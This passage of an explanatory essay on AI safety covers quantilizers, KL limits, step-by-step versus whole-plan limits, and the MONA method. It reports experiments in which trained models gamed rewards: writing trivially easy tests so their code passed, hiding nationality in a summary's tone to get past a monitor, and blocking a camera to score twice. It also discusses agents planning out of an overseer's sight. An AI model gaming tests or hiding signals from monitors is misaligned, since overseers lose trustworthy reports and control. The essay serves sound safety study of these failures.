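Making the disaster a trillion times rarer only halves the maximum probability that the KL budget allows it. Keeping the probability of the one-in-a-trillion disaster to 2 × 10⁻⁸ would require a KL budget of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats, which would leave the agent almost no room to do anything useful.

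These figures are worst cases, and an agent would use its budget this way only if the disaster scored well. But nobody knows in advance which harms the score leaves out. Carey restates Taylor's result that the worst hidden harm from a strategy depends on its largest ratio, so a low average ratio does not prevent severe harm. He also warns that optimizing a weighted sum of reward and imitation can lead to arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong.

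Developers also have trouble choosing the size of a KL limit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the divergence isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. If the people in charge can't see that the agent is exploiting a flawed reward, they can't tell that the limit is too loose. The researchers think it is also difficult to choose q and the base distribution for a quantilizer.

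### When costs add instead of multiplying

The factor (1/q)ⁿ covers any kind of disaster, including one that happens only if every choice goes a particular way. The bound is much tighter if each choice causes harm separately.

Taylor considered a series of independent games whose hidden costs add up. In each game, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the same bound holds for the total, however many games there are. Suppose an assistant writes 100 unrelated letters, each of which would have a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of causing a disaster if a person wrote it. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 that picks each letter separately has at most about a 2 × 10⁻¹² chance of causing a disaster with any of them.

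Independent games also show that an agent can score much lower by choosing a complete policy at once than by choosing step by step. Suppose the base distribution makes 100 choices by tossing a coin, and the score is the number of heads. An agent that picks at random from the better half of all complete sequences gets about 54 heads on average, barely above the 50 expected by chance. An agent that picks from the better half at every toss gets 100. This may partly explain MIRI's warning about repeated games.

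In research, each experiment changes what the next one should be, so research is not a series of independent games. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, extended Taylor's idea to Markov decision processes, in which an agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Kosoy assumes that each state carries an unknown penalty of zero or more, and that the penalty for an episode is the average across the states the agent passes through, usually with more weight on earlier ones.

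Let Z(s) be the weighted share of time spent in state s. If people's average penalty is at most 1, the worst average penalty an agent can suffer is

max over s of Z_agent(s) / Z_people(s)

Suppose people spend 1% of their time in some state. The penalty there could be as high as 100, provided it is zero everywhere else. An agent that spends 5% of its time in that state would then incur an average penalty of 5. In the worst case, all the harm is in the state with the largest ratio of the agent's share of time to people's share. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximizes expected reward minus a fixed multiple of this largest ratio.

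The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so a long project is no worse than a short one as long as the agent divides its time among the states roughly as people do. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem if it is given the states, rewards and transition probabilities. When the weights on later states shrink by a constant factor at each step, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random.

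The result assumes that each state has its own harm and that these harms add up over time. If a disaster requires a combination of forty choices, the state must record which ones the agent has made. People reach the state "all forty made" once in a trillion projects, so an agent that always reaches it has a ratio of about a trillion. Assuming additive harm therefore helps with harms that build up gradually, like small amounts of pollution, but not with a harm that appears only when the last choice is made.

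A breakthrough is a problem for the same reason. By definition, people hardly ever reach the state of having made one, so the unknown penalty there could be enormous. Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI mentions as a possibility, might help. The designers would specify a limited domain where the agent must have little impact and let it have a large impact elsewhere. For this to work, they would have to know beforehand where serious harm could happen.

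### The clerk argument

An older idea from the theory of computation gives another reason to doubt that limiting each step limits the whole. A clerk with a pencil, enough paper and a book of simple rules can carry out any computation that a computer can. A typical rule might be to replace a 1 with a 0 and move one square to the left. Alan Turing used a similar picture in 1936 to define computation.

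Each of the clerk's steps is very ordinary. Given the rule and the symbol in front of her, a careful clerk takes the right step almost every time. But you can't tell from the steps whether the whole computation is adding up a payroll or planning a war, and the clerk needn't understand it either. So an agent allowed to take any step that a person would be likely to take is allowed to run any program, at least where following rules is a normal thing to do.

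This affects one claimed advantage of quantilizers. An agent that aims for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since a maximizer would certainly succeed. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the work to a maximizer counts as bizarre under its base distribution. That defence works for an agent that chooses complete plans, because few people plan to build a maximizer. It is much weaker for an agent that chooses one step at a time, because programmers write loops, call search routines and rent servers every day, and a sequence of such steps could produce a maximizer.

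The clerk argument doesn't refute a ratio cap on the whole path. Suppose the agent writes a program of 1,000 characters, and each character adds 2 bits of departure from what people would write. The agent is then 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as people to write that program, far more than any reasonable cap would allow. If somebody else has already published the program, the agent can run it with very little departure from human behaviour. The ratio cap still holds, but the base distribution's chance of disaster is higher because people might run the program too.

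Time limits what a real clerk can do. At one operation a second, she would need about 32 years to do a billion operations, and long before finishing she would probably ask what they were for. An imitation of her running on fast hardware could finish much sooner. Whether it would also ask depends on how much of her curiosity the designers kept and on whether anyone acts on the answer.

### Judging the steps

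A natural reply to the clerk argument is that someone should judge each step by where it leads. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from an organisation working on AI for literature reviews, calls this supervising process, as opposed to supervising outcomes. People expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because engineers understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though nobody had launched many similar telescopes and counted the successes. Likewise, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements can look for relevant studies, reject those with a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. Each part of the work makes sense by itself, and a person can check it.

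The main difficulty is dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. If developers manage that, they can train an AI on human examples and feedback for each short task. Ought describes the result as safe by construction, because nothing in the system has a reason to manipulate a measure of final success. The approach requires people to understand how each part contributes to the whole, and the clerk lacks that understanding.

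Ought also expects strong pressure to abandon the approach, because training the whole system on its final results will nearly always improve the measured result. Under that training, though, the parts gradually stop doing the jobs people gave them. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end have already replaced more structured ones.

Rewarding each step is not enough if training also rewards steps for what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to take steps that set up a later reward hack, even if every step scores well.

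Their method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The agent learns to maximize only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

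### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings, using the same rewards for both. In two of the settings, the agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and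 they think this affected what it learned.

Each of the easy tests was good on its own, and a reviewer who checked only whether it was correct would have approved it. The harm came from combining a weak set of tests with code written to match them. This is a small, real example of how steps that are each acceptable can produce a result that isn't.

In the other language task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed more doubt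 about an English applicant's identical finances. Changing only the nationality changed this model's decisions but not those of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, it did the task without blocking the camera for at least one planning distance.

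The approval has to come from a prediction. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and seeing how well it did. The trained model soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, and the fixed copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that even a prediction market could bring the problem back, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without telling anyone about it.

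### What judging the steps can't guarantee

MONA does not provide the quantilizer's numerical bound. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but they do not prove that the agent will never follow a harmful plan. An agent can still take the first step of a trick because that step looks good for other reasons. It can also exploit a flaw within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers.

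Step size therefore matters here too. The researchers recommend the largest step that the overseers can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They admit that this may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

MONA compares well with imitation on usefulness. Suppose the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after taking over from each action, and approves actions on that basis. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then earns at least as much reward as the expert on average. In the forty-step breakthrough, the agent could therefore take the good step every time, if the overseer could recognise it. The KL divergence from human behaviour would be 40 bits, but a person would have judged each choice.

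MONA is least useful for discoveries whose steps look wrong until the end. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that leading players at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because it could reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

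Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more doubtful. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he agrees that this kind of training does not directly reward an AI for seizing power in the real world. But an AI could think for five hours, out of sight, before proposing to send an email. To think well, it may need its own goals and skill in planning, and its next email could begin a plan that nobody can reverse. Its earlier proposals would have scored well because caring about the future usually helps an AI predict what an auditor will like.

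Byrnes also expects the approach to make advanced systems much less useful. The AI would care only about how its next proposal looked to an auditor who never saw the consequences. He argues that it would avoid steps that make sense only to someone who knows the project well, unless the auditor was willing to do about as much work as repeating the project up to that point. Allowing very little hidden thinking per step would remove most of his worry about secret plans, but he doubts that the AI could then do much useful work.

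Byrnes mostly sides with Karnofsky against Soares. He thinks a system trained almost entirely to imitate human text would probably plan only in human ways and for human ends, though he doubts that such training can produce a very capable system. In his view, long hidden thinking followed by approval of its result works against the safety that imitation provides. A developer who adds human approval to an imitator may therefore lose some of that safety.

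If a disaster needs three recognisably harmful steps and an overseer has a 90% chance of catching each one, all three will get through about one time in a thousand. This assumes that the overseer's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the agent has learned what the overseer tends to miss. If none of the steps looks harmful by itself, checking them separately may not help at all.

### Limits that can be both useful and safe

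An agent can choose one step at a time and still obey a ratio cap on the whole path. Suppose the cap is 1,024, or ten doublings. Each time the agent picks from the better half of what a person might do, it uses one doubling, and after ten it can only imitate the person. However long the project lasts, no path can become more than 1,024 times as likely as it would be if the agent only imitated, so a disaster with a base probability of 10⁻¹² stays at about 10⁻⁹ or less. If the agent can judge possible steps before acting on them, its ten selections take about twenty draws, while finding an equally selective complete policy takes about a thousand.

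A cap of 1,024 is enough for a breakthrough if the agent's choices account for only 10 of the 40 bits, but it is too low for the agent to reliably make one if its choices account for all 40. A cap high enough for that would also allow the one-in-a-trillion disaster to become nearly certain.

Good plans also have to be more common than harmful ones that score equally well. Suppose one human plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest score. A quantilizer over complete plans will choose a harmful plan 1% of the time with q = 1/100, and every time with q = 1/10,000. If good plans are as rare as the harmful ones, no value of q will make a good plan more likely to be chosen than a harmful one.

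If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, the designers can allow many more selections, because a limit on the factor by which each choice can increase harm also applies to the total. That suits an agent doing many unrelated tasks. For a single long project, the designers would need a reason to think that no combination of steps does much more harm than the same steps would do separately.

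A human could approve steps that exceed the agent's cap at a few important points. The numerical guarantee would not apply to those steps, and safety would depend on someone noticing what each one would do when combined with everything the agent has already done.
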